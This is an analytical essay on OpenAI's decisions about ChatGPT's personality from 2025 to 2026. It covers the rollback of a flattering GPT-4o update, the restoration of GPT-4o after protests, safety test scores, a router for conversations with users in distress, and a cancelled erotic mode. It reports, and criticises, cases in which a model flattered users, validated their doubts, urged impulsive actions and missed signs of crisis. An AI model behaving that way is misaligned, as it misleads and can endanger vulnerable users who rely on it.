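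Fear for the company's reputation is harder to document, because nobody at OpenAI has named it as the reason. Hill and Valentino-DeVries call the episode an embarrassing reputational stumble, but that is their description. Nick Turley recalled thinking that "we need to solve it frickin' quickly", which conveys urgency but not what he feared. The best evidence is that OpenAI changed how it described the fault. On Sunday Altman called the personality annoying. By 2 May the company was writing that HH had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that this raised safety concerns, including about mental health. OpenAI decided to withdraw the update while the public was still mostly complaining that ChatGPT had become ridiculous.

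There is little evidence that lost revenue played a part. Cancelled subscriptions are unlikely to have shown up over one weekend, and no account mentions any. OpenAI restored the older model to free users before paying ones, though it may have done so for technical reasons. The return rate, the commercial measure OpenAI followed most closely, had been higher for HH.

Lambert argues that retention was never the motive for the update. After talking to people who train model behaviour at several laboratories, he reports that user retention "isn't remotely on their radar". That may be true of the trainers, but the product managers used return visits as a measure of success. Either way, the company gave up a version that had done better on its own metrics. Public complaints from a vocal minority were therefore the decisive pressure, probably because they made existing doubts inside the company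 too embarrassing to ignore.

### Promises and their record

On 29 April OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight in training, let more users test updates before release and offer a choice of default personalities. On 2 May it made more specific commitments. It would treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative or an A/B test looked good. It would also add sycophancy tests to its launch process, sometimes let volunteers try models early in an "alpha" phase, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. If the blocking rule had applied in April, Model Behavior's doubts would have had a formal place in the decision.

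The first promise OpenAI kept was to test for sycophancy. For GPT-5, it scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training, which goes further than testing before launch. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5s Are Alive* (2025), still judged that the fast model's sycophancy "isn't great". OpenAI then stopped publishing a comparable score, and the safety sections of its system cards for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant contain none. The company may still run the test, but outsiders cannot check whether it does.

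OpenAI published results from new tests for two related problems, mental health and emotional reliance. It had neither test when it released a new version of GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, on 15 August 2025, but it later tested that version. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the scores, which run from 0 to 1 and measure how often the model avoids replies that break OpenAI's policy. The test conversations were chosen because earlier models had handled them badly.

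| Version | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, 15 August 2025 | 0.273 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5 Instant, 3 October 2025 | 0.926 | 0.976 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | 0.883 | 0.945 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant, December 2025 | 0.995 | 0.938 |

The figures come from two documents, and OpenAI warned that the tests might change, so small differences between rows mean little. The October jump is too large to dismiss. Willison complained that OpenAI gave "vanishingly little detail" about what the tests contain.

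GPT-5.1 Instant was an early test of OpenAI's promise to block launches. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) acknowledged that the model had regressed slightly from the October version on mental health and emotional reliance. OpenAI launched it while investigating, on the grounds that it still beat the August version. Live measurements during A/B testing suggested a slight improvement on mental health and a decline on emotional reliance, but neither result had much statistical confidence, which OpenAI attributed to the rarity of bad replies and the small size of the tests. A month later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported a large gain on mental health, while the Instant model's score on emotional reliance stayed about the same.

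In April 2025 OpenAI had given a live trial more weight than its testers' unease, and in March 2026 a live trial again helped it decide to launch a model despite signs of a problem. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), the new model did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on self-harm in both the standard test and a new one that simulates long conversations. OpenAI launched it after a live experiment showed no increase in bad replies, although the company itself had warned that such trials detect rare harms poorly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant's results on the long-conversation test were largely comparable with GPT-5.3 Instant's.

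None of this proves that OpenAI broke its promise, because a launch that it blocked over personality would leave no public trace. Its later safety overview for GPT-6 Astra (2026) mentions an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff may use it internally. That requirement accompanied protections against harmful cyber actions, and the overview does not connect it with flattery.

No alpha phase appears in the release notes up to August 2026, though OpenAI had promised one only "in some cases". OpenAI did deliver the promised choice of personalities, and by late 2025 customers could pick styles such as "candid" or "friendly".

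OpenAI has a mixed record on its promise to announce small changes. Its release notes now include modest adjustments, such as a March 2026 update that cut teaser phrases from GPT-5.3 Instant's replies, but few entries list known limitations. The notes have no entry for the release of the o4-mini version that OpenAI withdrew in June 2025, five weeks after the promise, so readers learned of it only when it was gone. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI deliberately reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a problem at two settings, and did so by mistake at a third, called Extended. It disclosed the cuts in the notes 25 days later, on 4 February, when it restored Extended. It said it had made the deliberate cuts because it had observed that users prefer faster responses.

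## Paying subscribers and the return of GPT-4o in August 2025

GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model for a little over three months after OpenAI withdrew the update that had made it flatter users. On Thursday 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 as the new default and removed GPT-4o and seven other older models from the menu. About a day later, Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan, and by the following Tuesday every paying customer had it on the main menu. OpenAI never restored it for free users.

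### Five days, from removal to the main menu

ChatGPT users had no warning. Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that the old models vanished from an account as soon as it received GPT-5, and that conversations begun with GPT-4o reopened in the new model. Developers could still use the older models through the API. In April, OpenAI had given 20 days' notice before retiring GPT-4 from ChatGPT, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*.

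The company's stated reason was simplicity. Altman told reporters before the launch that the old list of models was a "very confusing mess", as Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*. Altman also disclosed that on a given day before GPT-5, fewer than 1% of free users and only 7% of Plus users had used a reasoning model, the slower kind that works through a problem before answering. Willison (2025) took this as a sign of how few people had used the menu to switch from GPT-4o. Usage data cannot show whether people stay with the default because they like it or because they have never looked at the alternatives, but OpenAI could easily have concluded from these figures that hardly anyone would miss the menu.

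The router that chose which version of GPT-5 answered each message was out of service for part of the first day of the launch. Altman admitted on X that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Reddit users complained about short replies and about reaching their usage limits too quickly (MacRumors, *ChatGPT Plus Users Can Keep Using GPT-4o After Complaints About GPT-5*, 2025).

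On Friday 8 August, Altman and his colleagues took questions from users on Reddit. One user wrote that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend", and Altman replied that he was "working on something now", according to TechRadar's *'We hear you'*. In another comment, shortly before noon Pacific time, he said that OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for Plus users and would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". That condition left OpenAI free to withdraw the model again. It did so in February 2026, when Fortune (2026) recalled Altman's promise.

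Altman made the promise in a Reddit comment on 8 August, though Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* dates it to Sunday 10 August. Willison copied the comment onto his blog six minutes after Altman posted it and noted the time, and MacRumors reported the promise the same day. Platformer may have had in mind Altman's posts from that weekend. In one of them he wrote at length about people's attachment to particular models and called it a mistake to suddenly remove models that "users depended on in their workflows".

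At first Plus users had to turn on a setting to see GPT-4o. On 12 August Altman announced that the model was back in the menu by default for all paying users, and that OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" if it ever removed it. According to VentureBeat, this covered plans from Plus to the Enterprise and Edu contracts that companies and universities buy. Subscribers could also turn several other old models back on, but OpenAI kept GPT-4.5 for the $200 Pro plan because it used too many GPUs, the chips that run the models.

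Some customers had never lost GPT-4o. BGR's *GPT-5 Is Available For Free To All ChatGPT Accounts* (2025) reported that Pro, Team and Enterprise users could still reach the older models through a setting. TechRadar's *OpenAI is pulling older ChatGPT models following GPT-5 launch* reported that Enterprise and Edu customers would keep them for 60 days.

| Plan | Access to GPT-4o from 7 August | Altman's promise on 8 August | Access from 12 August |
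|---|---|---|---|
| Free | None | None | None |
| Plus ($20 a month) | None | Return as an option | Main menu |
| Team ($30) and Pro ($200) | Through a setting | Not needed | Main menu |
| Enterprise and Edu | For 60 days | Not needed | Main menu |

OODA Loop's *I talked to Sam Altman about the GPT-5 launch fiasco*, an extract from an article in The Verge, reports that Altman himself decided to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. By contrast, nobody outside OpenAI knows who approved the flattering update in April.

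### What the exclusion of free users shows

Users on more expensive plans had better access to GPT-4o. OpenAI kept the model on its most expensive plans even before anyone complained, restored it to Plus subscribers after a day, and did not restore it for free users. Free users presumably complained too. Altman's reply on Reddit, "we hear you all on 4o", addressed everyone, and he could not have told who was paying because Reddit doesn't display a commenter's ChatGPT plan.

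This looked like a sales tactic to some observers. Windows Central's *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit* compared the episode to a dealer's first free dose. Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* (2025) objected that many vulnerable people who could not pay $20 a month would go without a companion they relied on.

Cost is a plausible alternative explanation. Altman told reporters a week after GPT-5's launch that OpenAI was "out of GPUs". According to BGR, free users could send GPT-5 only ten messages every five hours before ChatGPT moved them to a smaller model, which suggests that capacity was tight. OpenAI had been running GPT-4o for free users until the day of the launch, but restoring it for them would have meant running it alongside its replacement for hundreds of millions of people.

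The two explanations are hard to separate, because a company short of chips will naturally give them to paying customers. Under either explanation, protest alone did not get the model back for free users. Their exclusion is weaker evidence that Altman acted because he feared cancellations.

OpenAI made other concessions that reached free users. On 7 August it had announced that it would retire Standard Voice, its older spoken mode, in 30 days. On 9 September it kept the mode running, explaining that it had heard Standard Voice was "special to some folks", and its notice did not limit the decision to subscribers. On 15 August it made GPT-5's default personality warmer for everyone after users had called it too reserved, adding small acknowledgements such as "Good question" and "Great start". Altman wanted the new personality to be "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o" (Heath, 2025, *ChatGPT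 won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*). This change probably cost OpenAI little, because it was already running GPT-5 for everybody.

### Exit and voice

Hirschman's distinction between exit (leaving) and voice (complaining) helps explain why a complaint from a Plus subscriber, who can withhold $240 a year, can count for more than a free user's. When customers leave, the company doesn't necessarily learn why. Complaints tell the company more, but it can ignore them if the people complaining have no other option and nothing to withhold.

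Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, used the same distinction to explain why people campaigned so loudly for GPT-4o but seldom wrote about moving to a competitor. Earlier research on social media platforms had found that users are more likely to protest when they would lose a lot by leaving and have few proper channels for complaint. Many people relied on ChatGPT for work or study. Those who thought of GPT-4o as a companion also believed that its personality belonged to that one model, so no rival could supply it. One user wrote of a companion named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

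Users could still leave ChatGPT and keep using GPT-4o, because OpenAI sold the model to developers. Willison predicted a small but determined rush to outside chat services built on it. These services presumably would not have had the person's ChatGPT history. They would have suited people willing to look for them, but most of those who wanted GPT-4o back probably just wanted the app they had used on Wednesday.

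Attachment to one model also makes a threat to cancel more credible, because a person who pays mainly to talk to GPT-4o has little reason to keep paying without it, however good its replacement is. The same attachment meant that OpenAI stood to gain from restoring the model only on paid plans, since some free users would subscribe to get it back. Windows Central expected plenty of them to do so.

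### Cancellations, threatened and measured

Many users threatened to leave. One Reddit post, which Platformer said had 10,000 upvotes, accused OpenAI of the "biggest bait-and-switch in AI history" and declared "I'm done". The poster said that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety, depression and some of the darkest periods of their life. BGR's *Don't Like ChatGPT 5?* (2025) judged that OpenAI had to react quickly or risk alienating people who paid for a premium service. Ticong (2025) went further and referred to cancellations in its headline, *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*.

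OpenAI has not published how many subscribers cancelled that week. Upvotes are not a reliable substitute, because they are free and may come from people who have never subscribed. Even if all 10,000 upvotes had come from Plus subscribers who then cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $200,000 a month, a small sum for a company that had five million paying users of its business products alone.

The figures that Altman did release showed growth, but they don't rule out a loss of subscribers. He said that ChatGPT was reaching a new high in users every day. That total included free users, and a heavily publicised launch would draw in newcomers, so it could rise while subscribers were leaving. He also said that API traffic had doubled in 48 hours, though Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* says that API revenue doubled. Both measure business from developers, who had not lost GPT-4o.

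The speed of the decision also makes it less likely that OpenAI was responding to a large measured loss of subscribers. About a day after GPT-5 launched, while OpenAI was still rolling it out, Altman promised to bring back GPT-4o. His staff could see cancellations as they came in and may have seen a worrying number, but they had little time to learn whether the trend would last.

Altman and his colleagues described the episode as a failure to understand their users. Altman told reporters at a dinner on 14 August that the company had assumed almost everyone would be happy with an upgrade. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told The Verge that not continuing to offer GPT-4o, at least for a time, was "a miss", and that he had been surprised by how attached people were to it. Al-Sibai's *OpenAI Seems Really Confused About Why People Use ChatGPT* quotes a podcast interview in which Turley said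 that the passion of Reddit users on both sides of the argument had "recalibrated me a bit".

These statements deserve some skepticism. OpenAI had invited the reporters to dinner after a bad week, and Platformer described the company as clearly doing damage control. Turley and Altman also already knew that some users were attached, though they may have underestimated how many. Altman wrote in a long post that weekend, recorded in Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025), that OpenAI had been following the matter closely for about a year. Some of the most attached users had emailed Altman in March.

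*GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, offers a rival explanation, attributing the return of the older models to the router's failure at launch. The fault made GPT-5 look worse than it was, and it may have made Altman less confident in defending the removal. But he said on 8 August that GPT-5 would seem smarter from that day, and four days later OpenAI still made GPT-4o more prominent on the menu. Repairing the router also could not satisfy people who missed the old model's personality.

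Public complaint was probably the decisive pressure for bringing GPT-4o back, and access required a paid subscription. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) likewise describes a backlash that forced Altman to reinstate the model. A threat of lost revenue may well have backed the complaints, but no published figure shows that large numbers of people cancelled.

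### What people wrote under #keep4o

Lai's study, the closest view of the protest in its first days, covers public English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. After removing duplicates, Lai had 1,482 posts from 381 accounts, about four per account. Two researchers read every post and drew ten categories from what people had written.

About 13% of the posts (192) described depending on GPT-4o as a tool, for instance at work. About 27% (402) expressed an emotional attachment, and 93 posts did both. Roughly two-thirds did neither. One creative professional called losing the model without notice "a huge blow to business". Another user said they were in "full grief mode" and regretted not having had a chance to say goodbye to Hugh, their name for ChatGPT.

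Lai then asked why personal losses had turned into a shared demand. A program searched each post for language about losing a choice and scored it from 0 to 3, with the highest score for words such as "forced" or "imposed". It also searched separately for talk of rights, consent or a say in how the company is run, and for talk of friendship and grief. Of the posts that mentioned any loss of choice, 27.7% talked about rights, consent or a say in the company, compared with 14.9% of the others. Talk of friendship and grief was also somewhat more common in those posts (19.3% against 13.4%), but that difference could be due to chance.

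The link depends heavily on a small number of posts. Of the 31 posts that scored 3, 16 (52%) talked about rights. Another 41 scored 2 because they described a lost choice without the language of force. Only 14.6% of those talked about rights, no more than among posts with the lowest scores. Lai treats the apparent threshold as suggestive and does not claim that losing a choice caused anyone to protest.

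Some of the association may also result from how the categories were defined. Lai kept the two word lists separate, so no phrase could count twice. But the rights category covered claims about choice and consent, and a complaint that OpenAI had taken away a choice is already close to such a claim.

A larger limit is that Lai collected posts by hashtag. The sample consists of people who were already protesting, in English and on one site, so it cannot show how common their feelings were among 700 million weekly users. Some of the posts date from after Altman's promise, and a few thank OpenAI for it. X also does not record who had a ChatGPT subscription, although some posts make it plain, such as one that said "We paid for model choices, not a single forced funnel". Free users could share the grief in these posts but could not argue that they had paid for a choice of models. Lai found that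 paying customers in particular described the removal as an attack on their right to choose their own tools.

### Whether the restored model was less safe

OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers within days of launching GPT-5, although its tests, reported in the GPT-5 system card, had found GPT-4o more flattering than GPT-5. Shortly before the launch, OpenAI had also acknowledged instances in which GPT-4o "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency", in a post that Willison quotes.

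However, Turley said OpenAI removed GPT-4o to make the product simpler, and the company did not give safety as the reason. According to Roytburg, Altman told reporters that "way under" 1% of users had unhealthy relationships with the chatbot. He may be right, but 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users would still have been 700,000 people.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5 and GPT-4o were independently compared in October 2025 by psychiatrists at Stanford and Common Sense Media, which advises families on technology. The evaluators found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, but it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

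The most detailed published comparison is *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026). A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations of ten messages each, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks, a romantic approach to the chatbot and a minor who self-harms. The researchers ran every conversation five times each with GPT-4o, o4-mini (a reasoning model) and GPT-5-mini (a small model of the GPT-5 generation). A language model then scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 against clinical criteria.

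| Average score (higher is better) | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Detecting a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding harmful or overreaching advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |
| Weighted overall score | 9.07 | 9.20 |

The differences in crisis detection and advice were statistically significant, but those in empathy and the overall score were not. The averages also obscure low scores at particular moments. When the minor first began to disclose self-harm, GPT-4o's score for detecting the crisis fell to 3.6, while GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8. In the conversation about panic attacks, GPT-5-mini scored 7.64 for the safety of its advice, compared with 9.68 for GPT-4o. GPT-5-mini was quicker to notice danger but also more willing to give advice that the researchers thought should come from a professional.

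Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook this change in caution for a loss of empathy. Their data support the change in caution better than they support the claim about users' mistake. They tested replies and did not ask any users what they missed. Their scripted messages did not adapt to the model's answers, so the test could not reproduce the rapport that people described after months of conversation. A high score for acknowledging somebody's feelings is also weak evidence of humour, rhythm or familiarity, which may be what the protesters meant by warmth.

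GPT-5-mini is also not the model most subscribers used in August 2025. It is closer to what free users got, because ChatGPT switched them to a model of that name after they used up their ten messages. Even this match is approximate, because the researchers accessed GPT-5-mini through the API with their own short prompt.

On this evidence, the reversal gave some users what they had asked for and brought back a model that flattered more and was worse at noticing a crisis. GPT-4o was more careful about giving advice, though, so the reversal did not make ChatGPT less cautious in every way. The practical effect is uncertain. GPT-5 stayed the default, and users got GPT-4o only if they chose it. But those who chose it probably included many of the users most attached to it, whom OpenAI had reason to worry about.

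The case for restoring GPT-4o holds even if GPT-5 scored higher on average, because users had arranged their work around the older model and replacing it disrupted their routines. One Reddit commenter whom Willison quoted relied on GPT-4o for creative collaboration and long roleplay, and found GPT-5 different enough to affect their work. Other people used GPT-4o for advice about their lives. Casey Fiesler, a professor whose argument Willison summarised, thought that ChatGPT should be much more careful with such advice, but that taking it away without warning could itself be an unpleasant loss.

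Advance notice would have met part of that objection. Platformer proposed that companies give at least several months' notice before shutting off a model, except where there is a risk of catastrophic harm. It pointed to Anthropic, which announced in May 2025 that it would retire three Claude 3 models and withdrew them two months later. About 200 people held a mock funeral for the models in San Francisco on 2 August, a much quieter response than the one to GPT-4o's removal.

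### The router that overrode the menu

GPT-4o remained available, but from September 2025 OpenAI's router could send sensitive parts of a conversation, such as those with signs of acute distress, to one of the company's reasoning models, whichever model the user had chosen.

On 3 October, OpenAI changed where the router sent these conversations. It had updated GPT-5 Instant, the fast version, with help from mental health experts, and said the updated model handled them as well as the slower reasoning model did. OpenAI wrote in its model release notes that the router would send them to GPT-5 Instant whenever the user had selected GPT-5's automatic mode or any "non-reasoning model", a group that includes GPT-4o. The updated version had scored far higher on OpenAI's mental health test than the warmer version of 15 August.

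Somebody who used GPT-4o to plan lessons might never notice the router, but somebody who turned to it when they were desperate would get answers from a different model just when GPT-4o's manner mattered most to them. The change therefore partly reversed the August concession for the people who had campaigned hardest for it. It also addressed a weakness that Keeman and Keeman later measured, since GPT-4o did worst when a person was beginning to disclose a crisis.

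OpenAI was less open about the switch than Altman had led users to expect. On 8 August he had promised to make ChatGPT "more transparent about which model is answering a given query". Under the October arrangement, it would tell users which model was active "when asked", so those who did not ask had to infer the change from its tone.

No user campaign appears to have called for this routing, and OpenAI presented it as support for people in distress. Later in October, OpenAI added a Model Spec section on real-world ties, which discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. The section is at the "root" level, so neither developers nor users can override it. Subscribers could still pay for GPT-4o, but OpenAI no longer wanted any of its models to encourage the kind of reliance that had led some people to fight for the model's return.

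## Rivals, investors and staff: warmer models and a cancelled erotic mode

In October 2025, while OpenAI was making ChatGPT more careful with people in distress, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the whole company that the safer chatbot was not connecting with its users. On 14 October, Sam Altman promised in a post on X that ChatGPT would get a personality closer to GPT-4o's and offer erotica to verified adults. OpenAI released the warmer personality within a month, but it delayed the erotica twice and then shelved it.

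### "Code Orange" and GPT-5.1

Turley declared a "Code Orange" in the announcement and wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen." Hill and Valentino-DeVries learned the announcement's contents from four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack. It linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Since hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT every day, that meant adding at least ten million in under three months.

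OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November, writing in *GPT-5.1* (2025) that it had "heard clearly from users" that an AI should be enjoyable to talk to as well as smart. Users could now choose among eight personalities: Default, Professional, Friendly (formerly Listener), Candid, Quirky, Efficient (formerly Robot), Nerdy and Cynical. OpenAI also began a small experiment with finer controls over warmth, brevity and the use of emojis. Paying subscribers could keep GPT-5 for three months, so they did not lose the old model suddenly as they had in August.

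Altman's post, as quoted by Defector, had promised a chatbot that would act like a friend "only if you want it, not because we are usage-maxxing". Letting users choose a personality fits that promise, but the new default fits it less well. OpenAI described GPT-5.1 Instant as "warmer by default", so people who never opened the settings also got the warmer model.

OpenAI illustrated the difference with pairs of old and new answers. In one, a user has spilled coffee before a meeting and asks whether everyone thought they were an idiot. GPT-5 replied that most people probably didn't, while GPT-5.1 Thinking replied that they didn't and that they probably respected the user for carrying on. The newer answer is kinder, but it says more about what the others thought than a chatbot could know. OpenAI picked the example to advertise the model, so it is weak evidence of how GPT-5.1 usually behaved.

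In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's chief executive of applications, explained why the company offered a choice of personalities. One default could not suit more than 800 million people, she argued, and the company's research had found that many of them prefer a few simple options to a long list of settings. To illustrate the danger, she wrote that if she could edit her husband's traits, she might be tempted to make him always agree with her, which would be a bad idea. She described the boundary between personalisation and flattery as one of the central questions OpenAI was still debating.

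Code Orange probably did not start the work on a warmer model. OpenAI had already made GPT-5 warmer in August after users complained, and by 14 October Altman was promising the next version within "a few weeks", so much of the development must have been under way. The New York Times dates Turley's message only to October, so it could have come before or after Altman's post. The link between the message and GPT-5.1 is therefore a reasonable inference. Turley's announcement covered the chatbot's failure to connect with users, the pressure from rivals and the growth target together, which suggests that management treated complaints about coldness as a threat to growth.

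Users had asked for a warmer model, and competition made this urgent. That urgency may also help explain why OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 Instant despite its slightly worse safety scores, though no published document confirms this.

The pressure continued after the release. On 1 December Altman sent staff a "code red" memo in which he asked them to improve ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation, and delayed other products. The Wall Street Journal first reported the memo, and Newsday carried the Associated Press account. Google's upgraded Gemini model had just beaten OpenAI's on important benchmarks. Advertising plans were also put on hold, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a 'code red'*. OpenAI was willing to postpone a new source of income to keep its users, at least for a while.

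By March 2026 ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, up from 800 million the previous autumn. These weekly figures are not enough to determine whether Turley met his target for daily use, or whether a warmer model contributed to the growth.

### A promise that surprised the staff

OpenAI had barred developers from using its models for adult content since 2021. In August 2025 a podcast interviewer asked Altman for an example of a product that would raise growth or revenue but conflict with the company's mission. He answered that OpenAI had not put a "sexbot avatar" in ChatGPT yet (Fortune, 2025). Two months later he announced the erotica. He did not strictly contradict himself, because written erotica is not an avatar, but his position had shifted.

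In a passage of his post quoted in 404 Media's *ChatGPT's Hail Mary*, Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive because of mental health concerns, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems. He said the company could now allow more because it had mitigated the serious problems and was introducing age checks. After critics objected, he compared the plan to the way society treats R-rated films and said that OpenAI was not the world's "moral police".

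OpenAI also had commercial reasons. Altman had suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The announcement came amid reports that people were spending less time on ChatGPT. Rivals already offered something similar. Elon Musk's xAI had given Grok a sexualised anime companion called Ani earlier that year. Fortune (2025) cited an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that adult AI platforms had taken 14.5% of a market that OnlyFans used to dominate, up from 1.5% a year before.

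Altman had not warned his employees. Hours before he posted, OpenAI had introduced a council of outside experts on well-being and AI. The company later said it would ask this council how erotica might affect users, but it had already promised the product.

### Objections from advisers and staff

In January 2026 the council unanimously opposed the plan, The Decoder reported, citing the Journal. Its members argued that AI-generated erotica could make people emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would get access to it. One adviser, referring to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked building a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had told the council that it intended to go ahead regardless of its views.

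Some employees warned that people might use the erotic mode compulsively, seek ever more extreme material and withdraw from real relationships. Others doubted that erotica belonged at a company whose stated purpose is to make advanced AI benefit humanity. According to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*, one senior employee left over the issue and told the Financial Times that AI shouldn't replace friends or family.

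In early January, OpenAI dismissed another critic, its vice president of product policy Ryan Beiermeister, according to Gadget Review's *OpenAI's X-Rated Chatbot Plan Triggers Internal Revolt*. She had warned colleagues that the safeguards against child exploitation were inadequate. The dismissal followed allegations that she denied. OpenAI says it was unrelated to her safety concerns, and no published evidence establishes a connection.

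OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content. When it added such content to the training data, the models also produced illegal scenarios, including bestiality and incest, that were hard to filter out. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives the fullest retelling of the Financial Times's findings on this. The planned first version excluded erotic images, voice and video, but even text was hard to make safe.

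### What a 12% error would have meant

OpenAI planned to keep minors out partly with software that predicts a user's age from their behaviour. The Journal reported that at one point this software misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. The Financial Times put the error rate above 10%, according to Engadget. The Next Web's account of the Financial Times report gives roughly 10% and applies it to users of any age. The two newspapers may have reported different measures, so the Journal's figure is more useful for judging the risk to children.

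About 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week, so a 12% error rate would have marked about 12 million of them as adults. Only some of them would have looked for erotic chats, but the number is still large. A good overall score could obscure this error. If ChatGPT had 800 million adult users a week and the software recognised every one, it would be right about more than 98% of the 812 million accounts it treated as adult, despite letting in 12 million minors.

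OpenAI could let fewer minors through by demanding stronger evidence before it treated anyone as an adult, but it would then shut out more real adults, who would need another way to prove their age. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that the company told the Journal its software met industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. Both points may be true, but an error rate that is normal for the industry is a weak defence when the product is explicit and the users include 100 million teenagers.

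The 12% figure matters less if OpenAI also planned to ask for identity documents. Altman had promised erotica for "verified" adults, and the app's code contained an age verification step for a feature named "Citron Mode". However, The Next Web describes the approach as relying on prediction instead of firm identity checks. OpenAI never launched the mode, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the final check would have been.

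### Two delays and a cancellation

OpenAI missed Altman's December date and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the mode again, without setting a new date, to work on higher priorities such as intelligence and personality. "We still believe in the principle of treating adults like adults," a spokesperson said, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*.

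On 26 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the mode indefinitely. Most later coverage, including the headlines about an investor revolt, repeats that article, which relied largely on people familiar with the matter. Some accounts also blend it with the Journal's earlier report. For example, The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* combines the Journal's 12% figure with the investors' complaints from the Financial Times.

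OpenAI confirmed the hold. It said it wanted to do long-term research on the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment, because there was not yet enough "empirical evidence", and to drop "side quests" and concentrate on productivity tools such as coding assistants. Two people told the Financial Times that some investors had asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". Investors were also nervous because Grok had generated sexual images of real people and children, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026).

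The advisers' objection did not decide the matter, since OpenAI continued with the project after they unanimously opposed it in January. Staff opposition was just as old by March and had not stopped the project either. The technical failures had more effect. If the filters and the age check had worked, OpenAI would probably have launched in December, before its priorities changed. But a company that still wants a product usually responds to technical failures by delaying it again, as OpenAI had done less than three weeks earlier.

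By late March, the company's general direction had changed. In the same week, OpenAI shut down its video app Sora and scaled back Instant Checkout, a shopping feature inside ChatGPT. Both were consumer projects, largely unrelated to erotica or emotional dependence, that distracted from the business customers OpenAI was now courting. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) interpreted the retreats as preparation for an initial public offering. Gus Hurwitz, a law scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, told Axios that he saw "a pure business decision", made when legal or political uncertainty could frighten potential investors.

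OpenAI therefore probably cancelled the mode mainly because it was refocusing its business, with encouragement from investors. Technical failures had kept the mode unreleased until then. The evidence for the investors' role is weaker than the headlines imply. It rests on two unnamed people describing "some investors", and there is no public information about when those investors spoke or whether they threatened anything. OpenAI might have reached the same conclusion without them. Jessica Ji of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, stressed a different cause, the steady growth in public concern about child safety and mental health since Altman's announcement.

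### Whether investors protect users

Investors reportedly asked whether the gain justified the risk to the company. In an invented example, erotica would earn $100 million and carry a 5% chance of a scandal costing $5 billion. The expected loss of $250 million exceeds the earnings, so a careful investor would object. If erotica would earn $1 billion, the investor would approve even though the danger to users was the same, because this reasoning counts harm to users only when it is likely to cost the company money.

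The case of GPT-5.1 suggests that this weakness is real. The advisers mainly feared that erotica would make users emotionally dependent, and a chatbot that behaves like a warm friend raises a milder form of the same fear. But warmth could help keep hundreds of millions of users, while erotica would interest fewer people and embarrass the company in front of its business customers. No investor is publicly known to have objected to GPT-5.1.

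Still, investors stopped, or helped to stop, an erotic mode that a unanimous expert council could not. Their caution also passed on pressure from other people, because lawsuits over harm to users can cost investors money. OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and The Next Web reports that the company had listed them among the main risks to its business in a financial document shown to investors that same week. Investors may also have had less selfish motives, since Sriram of Reuters summarised the Financial Times as saying that they shared employees' concerns about the effect of sexualised AI on society.

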